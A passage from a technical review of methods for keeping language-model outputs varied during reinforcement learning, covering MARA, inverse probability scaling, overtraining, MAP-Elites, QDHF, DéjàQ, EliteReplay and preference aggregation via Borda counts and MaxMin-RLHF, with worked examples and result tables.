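The adjustment can be tiny. Suppose the river scores 0.90 and the weaver scores 0.80, both above a threshold of 0.75, and the river is nine times as common. The river is the anchor and keeps its reward of 0.90. At β = 0.01, the weaver's reward becomes 0.90 + 0.01 · ln 9, or about 0.922. The extra 0.022 multiplies the weaver's probability by nine relative to the river's.

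Training with the usual KL penalty can produce the same update as MARA by keeping the reference model's probabilities for bad answers and using the anchor's for good ones. In effect, MARA relaxes the penalty for answers that are good enough. *SAGE* also changes what the penalty ties the model to, but it uses signals such as the model's uncertainty during reasoning.

MARA ignores all differences in quality above the threshold τ, so an answer that barely passes counts the same as an excellent one. The choice of τ therefore determines much of what β determined before.

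MARA also equalises probability across strings of words rather than ideas. Of the four metaphors about time, the three sensible ones each get a third of the output, so two-thirds of it is still about rivers. GX-Chen and colleagues present MARA's lack of an outside diversity measure as an advantage, and it does keep computation low and make the method hard to exploit with gibberish. But without such a measure, MARA can't distinguish a paraphrase from a new idea.

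Long answers may benefit for a similar reason. Each extra word makes a text less likely under the reference model, and MARA gives less likely texts a higher reward. If each additional token lowers the log-probability by 1 on average, 300 more tokens add 0.3 to the reward at β = 0.001.

### Ones, twos and chat

In the simplest language test, Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, had to generate a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was correctly formatted. Under ordinary training, across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one run ended up giving only one answer, usually 1, which the original model already gave more often. With MARA, many runs learned to give the two numbers about equally often, with no loss of correctness.

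This is a clear success for MARA, but the result doesn't quite fit the theory of collapse behind the method. Both answers have the same reward, so the best policy should keep the original model's ratio between them. Unless that model almost never generated 2, the theory predicts a biased mixture of 1s and 2s rather than a single number. No optimum of this objective would favour 2, yet the phrase "most collapse into generating 1's" suggests that some runs did. Something during training must have pushed these models away from the optimum.

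For open-ended chat, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on WildChat prompts and tested it on *NoveltyBench* prompts. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a related algorithm that also scores each response relative to others in its group.

| Model | Score from the training reward model | Score from another reward model | Distinct answers | Embedding diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
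| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

GRPO barely reduced the number of distinct answers here, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments, so there was little collapse to repair. With standard errors of about 0.25, MARA with the usual penalty is indistinguishable from the original model and from RLOO. The forward version leads RLOO by about two standard errors. Neither version recovered the embedding diversity lost in training.

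The proof that all good answers become equally likely applies only to the usual penalty, so it doesn't explain why the forward version did best. The best-supported gain may be in quality, since both versions of MARA scored higher than GRPO and RLOO on a reward model not used in their training.

### Popular answers get bigger updates

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) gives a possible reason for the runs that settled on a single number. It studies the path training takes rather than its end point.

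Let each possible answer i have its own adjustable number zᵢ, called a logit, and let its probability pᵢ be exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. Suppose training raises the average reward r̄ in infinitely small steps, with no sampling noise. This idealisation is called gradient flow. Each logit then changes at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ · (rᵢ − r̄)

The factor pᵢ appears because an answer the model rarely gives is rarely reinforced. If two answers are equally good, the probability of the more likely one therefore grows faster. Sinha and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer loop. They conclude that the ratio of the leading answer's probability to any other answer's grows exponentially, and that collapse is inevitable even when the answers have equal rewards.

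An example with three answers can test that conclusion. Suppose answers A, B and C start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and have rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so A's logit rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's at 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and A's lead over B grows.

The rest of the path has an exact solution. Since r̄ = 1 − p_C, the two rates are always p_A · p_C and p_B · p_C. Divide one by the other, and p_C drops out:

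dz_A/dz_B = p_A/p_B = exp(z_A − z_B)

Integrating this shows that exp(−z_A) − exp(−z_B) is constant. The sum of the three logits is also constant. Together with A's share, these two constants determine B's and C's shares.

| A | B | C | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 1.67 |
| 66.7% | 28.6% | 4.7% | 2.33 |
| 73.5% | 24.5% | 2.0% | 3 |
| 82.9% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 90.8% | 9.1% | 0.09% | 10 |

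The loop does occur, and B loses most of its share even though it is just as good as A. The ratio has no upper limit but grows slowly, rising only from 1.67 to 2.33 by the time the wrong answer has fallen from 20% to 4.7%. Later it grows roughly with the square root of training time, so doubling the ratio takes about four times as much training.

A and B gain only at C's expense. As C disappears, the average reward approaches 1, so both advantages approach zero and the updates fade. A's lead in update size therefore shrinks too, but the argument for exponential growth relies on that lead staying constant or increasing. If all three rewards had been equal, there would have been no updates.

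With very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would make the ratio grow in proportion to time instead of the square root of time, but the model would still pass through the states listed in the table.

A KL penalty changes the picture more. Sinha and colleagues say their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation as long as the objective is still expected reward, but an objective with a penalty is no longer just expected reward. The penalty adds a term to each logit's rate of change:

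−β · pᵢ · (log(pᵢ/π_ref(i)) − KL(π ‖ π_ref))

This pushes down any answer that has risen far enough above its reference share. If the reference model is the starting policy, the ratio of A to B at the optimum is back to 1.67 to 1 for any positive β.

Real training uses small groups of samples and thousands of noisy steps, and a model that has almost stopped producing 2 seldom samples it again. A small β pulls the model only weakly back towards the reference ratio. These effects would explain the single-answer runs in the 1-or-2 test better than the target distribution does, though neither paper tested this explanation.

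### Dividing the reward by the probability

Sinha and colleagues remove the factor pᵢ by dividing each answer's reward by that answer's probability, a method they call inverse probability scaling (IPS). The training program treats that probability as a fixed number when it computes the update. Otherwise, the objective would be the average of r/p, which equals the sum of all the rewards whatever the policy, so changing the policy could not improve it.

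With the probability held fixed, each logit changes at the rate

dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ · R, where R is the sum of the rewards

This is the exact gradient of a different objective, F = Σ rₖ · log pₖ. The derivative of log pₖ with respect to zᵢ is 1 − pᵢ if k = i and −pᵢ otherwise, so multiplying by rₖ and summing over k gives rᵢ − pᵢ · R. If no reward is negative, F is highest when each answer's share is proportional to its reward, pᵢ = rᵢ/R, and Sinha and colleagues prove that the idealised training converges to that distribution.

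In the three-answer example, A's logit doesn't change at first, while B's rises at a rate of 0.4 and C's falls at the same rate. The model ends up giving A and B a probability of 50% each.

Maximising F is also equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the reward-proportional shares to the policy, so IPS uses the forward KL in the second of the two senses above, as a distance to a target. *MaD-RL* (2026) generalises this idea to any known target and several divergences. Like IPS, it estimates the model's current probabilities by counting sampled answers.

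Proportional shares have a drawback that MARA's threshold avoids. Even a poor score earns a share. If the river scores 0.90, the weaver 0.80 and the nonsense 0.20, the shares are 47%, 42% and 11%, so roughly one answer in ten is nonsense. The shares also depend on where the scoring scale puts zero, as DARLING's rewards do. If every score rises by 1, the nonsense gets 24%, and proportional shares don't work at all with negative scores.

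With only the river and the weaver, DARLING reaches the same 53% and 47% split as IPS, but it eliminates the nonsense that IPS keeps.

IPS-GRPO estimates each answer's probability from its frequency in the sampled group, then divides the reward by that frequency or by a small floor ε, whichever is larger. This works only if answers repeat. In a group of eight differently worded stories, each has a frequency of one-eighth, so every reward is multiplied by eight, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the change. For open-ended writing, a developer would first have to group responses by idea, which requires a judge like the one DARLING uses.

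### The grid and HypoSpace

Sinha and colleagues first tested IPS on grids where a program moves one step at a time and collects a reward when it stops. The highest rewards lie in several separate, symmetrical regions. On a two-dimensional grid, GRPO put most of its probability on one of these regions, while IPS-GRPO covered them all. The distance from a distribution proportional to reward was 0.0030 for IPS-GRPO and 0.028 for GRPO. On a four-dimensional grid, IPS reduced the distance by only 29%, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

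In another grid, two end points had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO almost always ended up at the first, even with an entropy bonus, while IPS-GRPO kept reaching both. The first end point is like the river idea, which can be worded in many ways. IPS-GRPO still used only a few of the paths to each end point, so a model trained this way might keep both metaphors but phrase each the same way every time.

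HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with several valid solutions, is closer to real use. In one puzzle, the model must produce a diagram of causes and effects that fits the results of some interventions. In another, it must produce a stack of blocks that matches a view from above, and in a third, a logical rule that fits some observations. Each puzzle has a finite list of solutions, so Sinha and colleagues could measure what share of them a trained 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model found.

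| Method | Causes and effects | Blocks | Logical rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains from any method in this family. The conditions are also ideal for IPS, because valid solutions all score 1, invalid ones score 0, and a program can check whether two solutions are the same. Shares proportional to score therefore give every valid solution an equal share and invalid ones none.

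The 43.9% is also the best result from the 15 combinations of group size and floor that Sinha and colleagues tried on the same puzzle. The others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, and even the worst was slightly better than GRPO. With a floor of 0.2, the result fell from 43.9% at a group size of 16 to 25.6% at 32, then rose to 42.2% at 64. Sinha and colleagues see a trade-off between accurate estimates and stable updates, but such a trade-off wouldn't normally produce a dip in the middle.

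### GFlowNets and FlowRL

Generative Flow Networks, or GFlowNets, were designed before IPS to produce each object with probability proportional to its reward. They build an object in steps, and they reach the right proportions when the flow of probability into each half-built object equals the flow out of it and the flow into each finished object equals its reward. FlowRL adapts the idea to language models. Sinha and colleagues object that such methods typically need extra networks, learned normalising constants or unusual training procedures, whereas IPS changes one line of GRPO.

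Their comparison gives little reason to rule out FlowRL, though. FlowRL did about as badly as GRPO on HypoSpace, and its reported distances on both grids were identical to GRPO's. That is odd for a method designed to match a reward distribution, and it may reflect how a rival group set the method up.

### Molecules

Researchers have also applied MARA and IPS to drug discovery, where chemists want many different candidates. A chemical language model writes molecules as strings of text, and a scoring program combines estimates of how well each molecule binds to a protein, how drug-like it is and whether chemists could make it. The SYNTH task accepts any route for making the molecule, while ALL-AMIDE accepts only routes built from certain reactions. Each method's developers compared it with REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, by counting unique molecules above a score threshold.

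| Task and threshold | REINVENT, GX-Chen's runs | MARA | REINVENT, Sinha's runs | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 5,695 | 7,371 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 418 | 1,580 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 1 | 1,478 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 0 | 20 |

MARA found 4% to 12% more molecules than REINVENT, but not more kinds of molecule. Near-copies count as unique molecules in that total, just as paraphrases count as separate strings. On a measure that counts broadly different structures, MARA scored 59 to REINVENT's 67 on SYNTH at the lower threshold, and their scores differed by at most one elsewhere.

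IPS's improvements look far larger than MARA's mainly because its baseline is weak. REINVENT found one suitable ALL-AMIDE molecule in Sinha and colleagues' runs and over 5,000 in GX-Chen and colleagues'. Sinha and colleagues allowed only 5,000 evaluations on this task, but that can't explain the gap, because REINVENT needed about 1,400 to find its first hundred molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' runs. Until someone runs both methods with the same set-up, the table can't show which is better, or whether IPS beats a well-tuned REINVENT.

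### Training for too long

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for mathematics in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that most of the damage from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer, comes from continuing to train on problems the model can already solve.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in eight attempts during training. If its true success rate is one in eight, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically 1. More training on that problem can barely improve pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions the model already samples most.

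Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on a separate test stayed around 72%. On two harder benchmarks, single-attempt accuracy rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's. Training on problems with more successes lowered it, and the drop grew with the number of successes.

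Their claim that one success in eight attempts practically guarantees a success in 256 is too strong. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has about a 4% chance of producing a success in eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. Some problems that look solved are therefore hard ones where the model got lucky, and training on them would still help. The experiment with failed problems supports the broader argument without relying on this approximation.

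The fall in pass@256 is hard to explain by the training target alone. With right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, the best policy nearly always solves any training problem that the reference model can solve at all, so its pass@256 on those problems couldn't drop. The loss appeared on new problems, which suggests that the network was applying a narrow set of approaches it learned in training. Some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable.

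For tasks like these, a developer can avoid much of the loss without MARA or IPS by stopping training early. Stopping at epoch 5 would have lowered the score on a single attempt by 0.4 points and raised the score at 256 attempts by 4.6 points.

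## MAP-Elites: keeping the best example of every kind

Every method so far tries to keep variety inside a model's probabilities, where making one answer more likely makes others less likely. Quality-diversity search avoids this trade-off by storing solutions in a separate archive, with a place for each kind. It comes from evolutionary computation, in which a program repeatedly makes random changes to existing solutions, scores the results and keeps the promising ones.

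### Searching without a goal

Quality-diversity search grew out of a proposal to drop the score entirely. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, argued that scoring candidates by their progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, illustrate this with a finger trap, a woven tube that grips your fingers when you pull them apart. To get out, you first have to push them together, which seems to make things worse. A search that kept only the moves that looked like progress would reject that first push.

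They call such problems deceptive and the unpromising steps that lead to a solution stepping stones. According to *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, the more ambitious the goal, the less useful the score is for working out how to reach it.

Their main test uses a simulated robot in a maze. The obvious score is how close the robot ends up to the exit, but some dead ends lie close to the exit, and a robot in one of them has to go somewhere that scores worse before it can do better. Novelty search ignores the exit and scores a robot x by how far its behaviour is from what earlier robots did:

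ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over i = 1 to k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones that were unusual in their time. If a robot's behaviour is defined as the place where it stops, a robot in a crowded dead end scores low and one in an unexplored corridor scores high. The program checks whether a robot has reached the exit only so that it can end the search.

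Novelty search found the exit in significantly fewer attempts than a search that rewarded closeness to it. In a second test, it produced two-legged robots that walked significantly further. At first it rewarded any new way of falling over, but once it had tried those, the robots could only do something new by staying upright for a while.

Lehman and Stanley argue that such a search won't wander forever in a maze, because countless different control programs end at the same spot, which limits the number of possible behaviours. That is a good argument for robots, but text has no such limit. A language model can produce new nonsense indefinitely, as MoDA's developers found when they rewarded only difference. Lehman and Stanley recommend the method for problems where the task limits what can happen.

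### Competition within a cell

MAP-Elites brings the score back but restricts which candidates compete with each other. Mouret and Clune (2015) describe the method in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Mouret and Clune credit Lehman and Stanley with observing that it makes little sense to have butterflies and bacteria compete with bears on speed. If you want the fastest creature of each type, each should compete only with its own type.

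The user makes three choices. A fitness function gives each solution a score, such as a robot's speed. A descriptor lists the features that make solutions different in kind, such as height and weight. The user then divides each feature into ranges, which gives a grid in which one cell might hold tall, light robots. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Generate some random solutions and place each in the cell that matches its descriptor, keeping only the best one per cell.
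2. Pick a stored solution at random and make a changed copy of it (a mutation), or combine parts of two.
3. Measure the new solution's fitness and descriptor.
4. Store it if its cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

For the metaphors about time, let the fitness be a reward model's score and the descriptor be the kind of thing that time is compared to. There are three cells, for rivers, crafts and machines, and four metaphors arrive in turn:

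| New metaphor | Score | Result | River cell | Craft cell | Machine cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.70 | enters an empty cell | 0.70 | – | – |
| River | 0.90 | replaces the first river | 0.90 | – | – |
| Craft | 0.55 | enters an empty cell | 0.90 | 0.55 | – |
| River | 0.85 | discarded | 0.90 | 0.55 | – |

MAP-Elites keeps the craft metaphor, although it is much worse than the discarded river metaphor, because it is compared only with other craft metaphors. Under the standard objective with β = 0.05, the best river metaphor would have ended up about 1,100 times as likely as the craft metaphor, even if the two had started equally likely.

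Researchers usually report an archive's coverage and its QD-score. Coverage is the share of cells that are filled, here two out of three. The QD-score is the sum of the stored fitnesses, here 0.90 + 0.55 = 1.45.

The QD-score can reward adding poor examples. A poor machine metaphor scoring 0.10 would enter the empty cell, bring coverage to 100% and raise the QD-score to 1.55. Improving the craft metaphor from 0.55 to 0.65 would raise the QD-score by the same amount. MAP-Elites has no minimum score for entering an empty cell, so anyone who wants to show users the whole archive has to add one.

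Mouret and Clune tested the algorithm on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina". The descriptor measured how long a network's connections were and how far the network divided into separate modules. With the same number of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than ordinary evolutionary search, random sampling or a version of novelty search with local competition. It also found the best single network, which is surprising because that is the only goal of ordinary evolutionary search.

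They again explain this by stepping stones. When they traced the ancestry of four elites, the lines of descent passed through distant parts of the grid, so networks that were useless in themselves may have been useful as ancestors. They call the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo all the experiments, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern.

### The descriptor decides which differences count

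Someone still has to choose the features, and a full archive can still be monotonous. A river metaphor, a craft metaphor and a machine metaphor could all be single, gloomy sentences that treat time as an enemy. Coverage would still be 100%, because the descriptor doesn't include mood, length or attitude toward time.

Suppose the designer also splits each cell into short and long metaphors. If the 0.90 river is short and the 0.85 river is long, both are now kept. The QD-score rises from 1.45 to 2.30, while coverage falls from two-thirds to a half because three of six cells are full. Both numbers changed even though the search found the same metaphors, so neither can be compared across different grids.

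Including every feature that might matter is impossible. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) point out in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with five levels each give 9,765,625 cells. The paper's alternative is to divide the space into a fixed number of regions, but then each region covers a wider range of solutions and still keeps only one.

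Elites in distant cells may also be similar in ways the descriptors don't measure. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, argue that high-performing solutions tend to share much of their underlying design even when they behave very differently, and use this to speed up the search. They also note that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. This is manageable when each evaluation is a quick simulation, but expensive when it requires a person or a large model.

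### Learning the descriptor from people

It is hard to list the features that make two pictures interestingly different, but easy to say which of two pictures looks more like a third. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, a project that began in 2023, build the descriptor from such judgements. Their method, QDHF, converts each solution into a few numbers, z, and uses these as the descriptor. If a judge finds solution 1 more similar to solution 2 than to solution 3, training reduces the loss

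max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

where D is distance and m is a margin. The loss is zero once solution 3 is further from solution 1 than solution 2 is, by at least m. As the search finds better solutions, QDHF collects new judgements about them and updates the descriptor, since features that separate bad solutions may not separate good ones.

Ding and colleagues first tested this on tasks where they knew the right descriptor, which was the position that a robot arm or a maze robot reaches. A program compared those positions in place of human judges. The table gives QD-scores on the true grid, both for everything the search found and for what remained in the final archive.

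| Task and descriptor | Everything found | Final archive |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, true positions | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Robot arm, learned from similarity | 72.5 | 56.4 |
| Robot arm, best result without feedback | 53.0 | 18.3 |
| Maze, true positions | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Maze, learned from similarity | 42.0 | 22.5 |
| Maze, best result without feedback | 40.0 | 22.9 |

The learned descriptor guided the search almost as well as the true one, but it was much worse for choosing which solutions to keep. In the maze, the final archive lost nearly half the QD-score of what the search had found, probably because the learned cells merged positions that the true grid keeps apart. With a learned descriptor, it is therefore safer to save every solution the search finds and sort them again later.

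The more interesting test used Stable Diffusion, which makes images from text. QDHF searched over the random numbers from which the model starts each image, and another model scored how well the result matched the prompt. When the prompt was a bear in a national park, QDHF produced bears from large to small in landscapes from rocky to green. Across 100 simple prompts, the average distance between QDHF's images was 0.517, compared with 0.405 when Ding and colleagues generated the same number of images and kept the best matches. Both sets of images matched their prompts about equally well.

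The distances have the same weakness as MoDA's, because the same similarity model supplied the training judgements and measured the result. A separate blind study with 50 people is better evidence. Participants found QDHF's images more diverse 67% of the time and the baseline's 25% of the time, and they preferred QDHF's images by 58% to 32%. The baseline was easy to beat on variety, though, because it chose images only by how well they matched the prompt.

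Two systems from 2026 apply MAP-Elites to training language models. One uses categories that its designers wrote by hand, and the other uses categories written by a language model. Neither involves asking people what counts as different. In both, a language model replaces the usual random mutations, because random changes would turn most sentences or programs into nonsense.

### DéjàQ stores problems instead of answers

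*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive to supply a model with mathematics problems during training. The descriptor is the setting of a word problem, one of eight, such as personal life, economics or science. The fitness is learnability, p · (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. This is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times in ten, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, so this measure favours problems the model can still learn from.

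The model in training also rewrites the problems. In one example, fog takes 256 minutes to cover 9 miles, and the question is how long it takes to cover a city 72 miles across. A "setting" mutation moves the fog into a scientific experiment and keeps the answer, 2,048 minutes. A "distractor" mutation adds a sentence about fog creeping over rooftops. A "symbolic" mutation changes the mathematics so that the fog slows down as it crosses, and the model has to work out a new answer.

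Röpke and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several ways and tested it on school problems with one or two extra clauses and on MATH-500, a set of harder problems.

| Training problems | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.4% | 62.6% | 68.0% |
| Random draws from fixed templates | 63.4% | 51.6% | 62.6% |
| Archive without rewriting | 64.2% | 46.4% | 63.2% |
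| Archive with new settings | 84.1% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Archive with all three mutations | 83.7% | 65.5% | 69.6% |

Much of DéjàQ's lead over the other trained models comes from avoiding the damage done by training on the fixed templates. Compared with the original model, DéjàQ shows a clear gain on problems with one extra clause, but its 1.6-point gain on MATH-500 is within the margin of error of about four points. The comparison shows that rewriting problems helped, but not that the grid did, because no version rewrote problems without sorting them into cells.

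When the original model used all three mutations, a stronger model judged 44% of its rewritten problems invalid. Learnability at first helped to filter these out, but after training the most "learnable" problems were more likely to be invalid. Röpke and colleagues suspect that inventing problems that are both new and correct becomes harder as the model improves. Learnability also can't detect a wrong answer key, so a faulty problem looks ideal if the model's answers match the key half the time.

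The eight settings also leave out some differences between examples. During development, smaller models began translating problems into Spanish, and sometimes mixed Spanish with the original language. The archive had no cell for language, so it neither encouraged nor prevented this.

None of these tests measures whether the trained model solves a problem in more than one way. DéjàQ varies the questions, but GRPO still reinforces the correct solutions the model already samples most.

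### EliteReplay stores answers and trains on them

*ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) directly targets the variety of a model's answers. The task is to turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Several quite different queries often return the right result, and a program can check this by running them.

Before reinforcement learning starts, the original model builds a separate archive for each of 1,000 questions. A second language model reads examples of correct queries and lists 24 approaches, such as joining two tables or nesting one query inside another. Each archive cell combines one approach with structural features of the query. The search picks an approach missing from a question's archive and prompts the model to write a query that uses it. The archive accepts only correct queries and keeps the shortest one in each cell.

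The model made 72 attempts per question. After the first eight, the archives had 1,132 occupied cells between them, and by the end they had 2,708. Moussa and colleagues chose 1,500 of the stored queries for training, which then minimises

(1 − μ) · GRPO loss + μ · replay loss

The replay loss is the average of −log π(y)/|y| over stored queries y, where |y| is the query's length in tokens. It grows without limit as the model's probability for a stored query approaches zero, so the model incurs a large penalty if it stops producing a stored approach. With μ = 0.05, the replay loss gets only a twentieth of the weight.

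The experiments used Qwen3.5-4B-Base and counted the different correct strategies in 128 attempts at each new question. On BIRD, which also supplied the training questions, EliteReplay averaged 9.1 strategies and the best competing method, MaxRL, averaged 6.2. The two methods solved almost the same share of questions at least once (74.8% and 73.7%), which shows that pass@k can miss a loss of variety. On Spider, a dataset with unfamiliar databases, EliteReplay averaged 9.4 strategies and the best competitor averaged 5.3.

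Variety matters to users when a question has two meanings. "Return the average earnings across all poker players" could mean calculating an average from individual earnings or looking up an average that the database already stores. With 128 attempts at each of 500 such questions, the original model produced correct queries for both meanings on 37.0% of the questions. That share fell to 4.2% after GRPO and 27.0% after EliteReplay, so EliteReplay prevented much of the loss.

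### Does the model become more varied, or only the collection?

MAP-Elites by itself collects varied outputs without changing the model that generates them. QDHF, for example, did not change Stable Diffusion, so a user who sent it the same prompt directly would have got the usual images. A company could show each user a different item from an archive, but it would need an archive for each prompt, and most prompts are new.

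EliteReplay did change the model. After training, Moussa and colleagues sampled from it directly without consulting the archive, and the extra variety appeared on questions that had never had one. They also trained versions that separate the effect of the archive from the effect of replaying it. These are the results on BIRD:

| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 128 | Correct strategies in 128 |
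|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 52–56% | 67.9% | 3.0 |
| Archive first, then GRPO | 56.9% | 68.5% | 3.0 |
| GRPO while replaying ordinary samples | 51.7% | 75.6% | 7.4 |
| EliteReplay | 52.5% | 74.8% | 9.1 |

The benefit of showing the model a varied archive before reinforcement learning with GRPO disappeared within 100 steps, and the model ended up with three strategies, as if it had never seen the archive. The variety survived only when the model kept training on stored answers throughout reinforcement learning, which lowered its single-attempt score by about four points.

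Most of the benefit came from replay rather than MAP-Elites. Replaying correct queries that the original model had produced without any directed search raised the number of strategies from 3.0 to 7.4, nearly three-quarters of the gain. The search for rare approaches added the remaining 1.7. A developer with a small budget could reasonably skip the grid and replay the original model's correct answers.

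Moussa and colleagues also count some queries as different strategies when they barely differ. For one football question, the original model wrote a query that found the highest number of goals and selected the team that had scored it. Another query did the same, then sorted the result and kept the first row, which changes nothing unless there is a tie. Their evaluation improves on MoDA's by not using the language model's labels to measure the results, but joins, nested queries and several other features appear both in the cells that guide the search and in the measure of success.

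The experiments cover one 4-billion-parameter model and one kind of task, where running a query determines whether it can enter the archive. For metaphors about time, a reward model's score would have to replace that check. If a bad craft metaphor scored high enough to enter an empty cell, the replay loss would keep training the model to write it.

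## MaxMin-RLHF: serving the worst-off group instead of the average

An archive can keep both a craft metaphor and a river metaphor, but a score still determines which craft metaphor it keeps. For open questions, that score usually comes from a reward model trained on the pooled choices of many people. When those people want different things, pooling their choices resolves the disagreement without anyone examining it. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method, treats groups with different preferences separately and trains the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst.

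### What pooled choices hide

Suppose a company shows two answers to a thousand people, and 700 choose the first. Everyone might slightly prefer the first answer and pick it 70% of the time, or 700 people might always pick it and the other 300 never. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same reward gap in both cases, and training with a small β then makes the first answer almost certain. That is fine in the first case, but in the second, 300 people almost never see the answer they want.

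*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not given to the reward model. In its example, a company trains an assistant to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students, so training removes that information. This benefits the majority a little but deprives poorer students of advice they need to pay for college.

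A larger reward model doesn't solve this. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that even if a Bradley–Terry model describes every individual perfectly, their pooled choices may not fit any Bradley–Terry model.

### Preference training as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what the reward model learns instead. An answer's Borda count is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random alternative:

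Borda(y) = average over y′ of P(y preferred to y′)

They prove that standard preference training ranks answers by this count, given unlimited data and a reward model free to give each answer any score. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero gives

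Borda(y) = average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher score.

In a made-up population, 70% of people belong to group 1 and 30% to group 2. Everyone always picks the answer they value more.

| Answer | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Weighted average | Borda count | Lower group value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
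| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.2 |

The average and the Borda count both select A here, but they can disagree. If group 1 valued B at 0.85 instead of 0.6, B's average would be 0.775, well above A's. Every comparison would still have the same result, so the reward model would still rank A first. The same problem occurs in the Pell Grant example, because comparisons don't record how much the minority cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

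Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers with broad appeal, sometimes over one that a narrow majority likes best. It is also sensitive to paraphrases. Suppose the comparisons include two slightly worse rewordings of B. Since everyone prefers the original B to its rewordings, B's count rises to 0.75, while A stays at 0.70, and B wins. Also adding two rewordings of A would put A back in front. So the minority may get a better or worse answer depending on which paraphrases the developer happened to sample. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions of an embedding space, but someone has to choose the embedding.

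Many developers remove even this accidental protection by taking a majority vote on each comparison before they train the reward model. The result is Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. A then wins with or without the paraphrases, and group 2's choices no longer appear in the data.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If group 2 made up 35% of the population, it could pretend to like B best, raising B's count from 0.50 to 0.675, above A's 0.65.

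Their own method predicts a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that people disagree. In a synthetic test, the method correctly identified the answers that divided the population, but a developer would still have to decide which side to serve.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with what they call an impossibility result. Let φ* be the parameters of a reward model that fits the pooled choices, and φᵤ those of one that fits group u alone. They show that

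‖φ* − φᵤ‖ ≥ ε · (1 − ηᵤ)/(4D)

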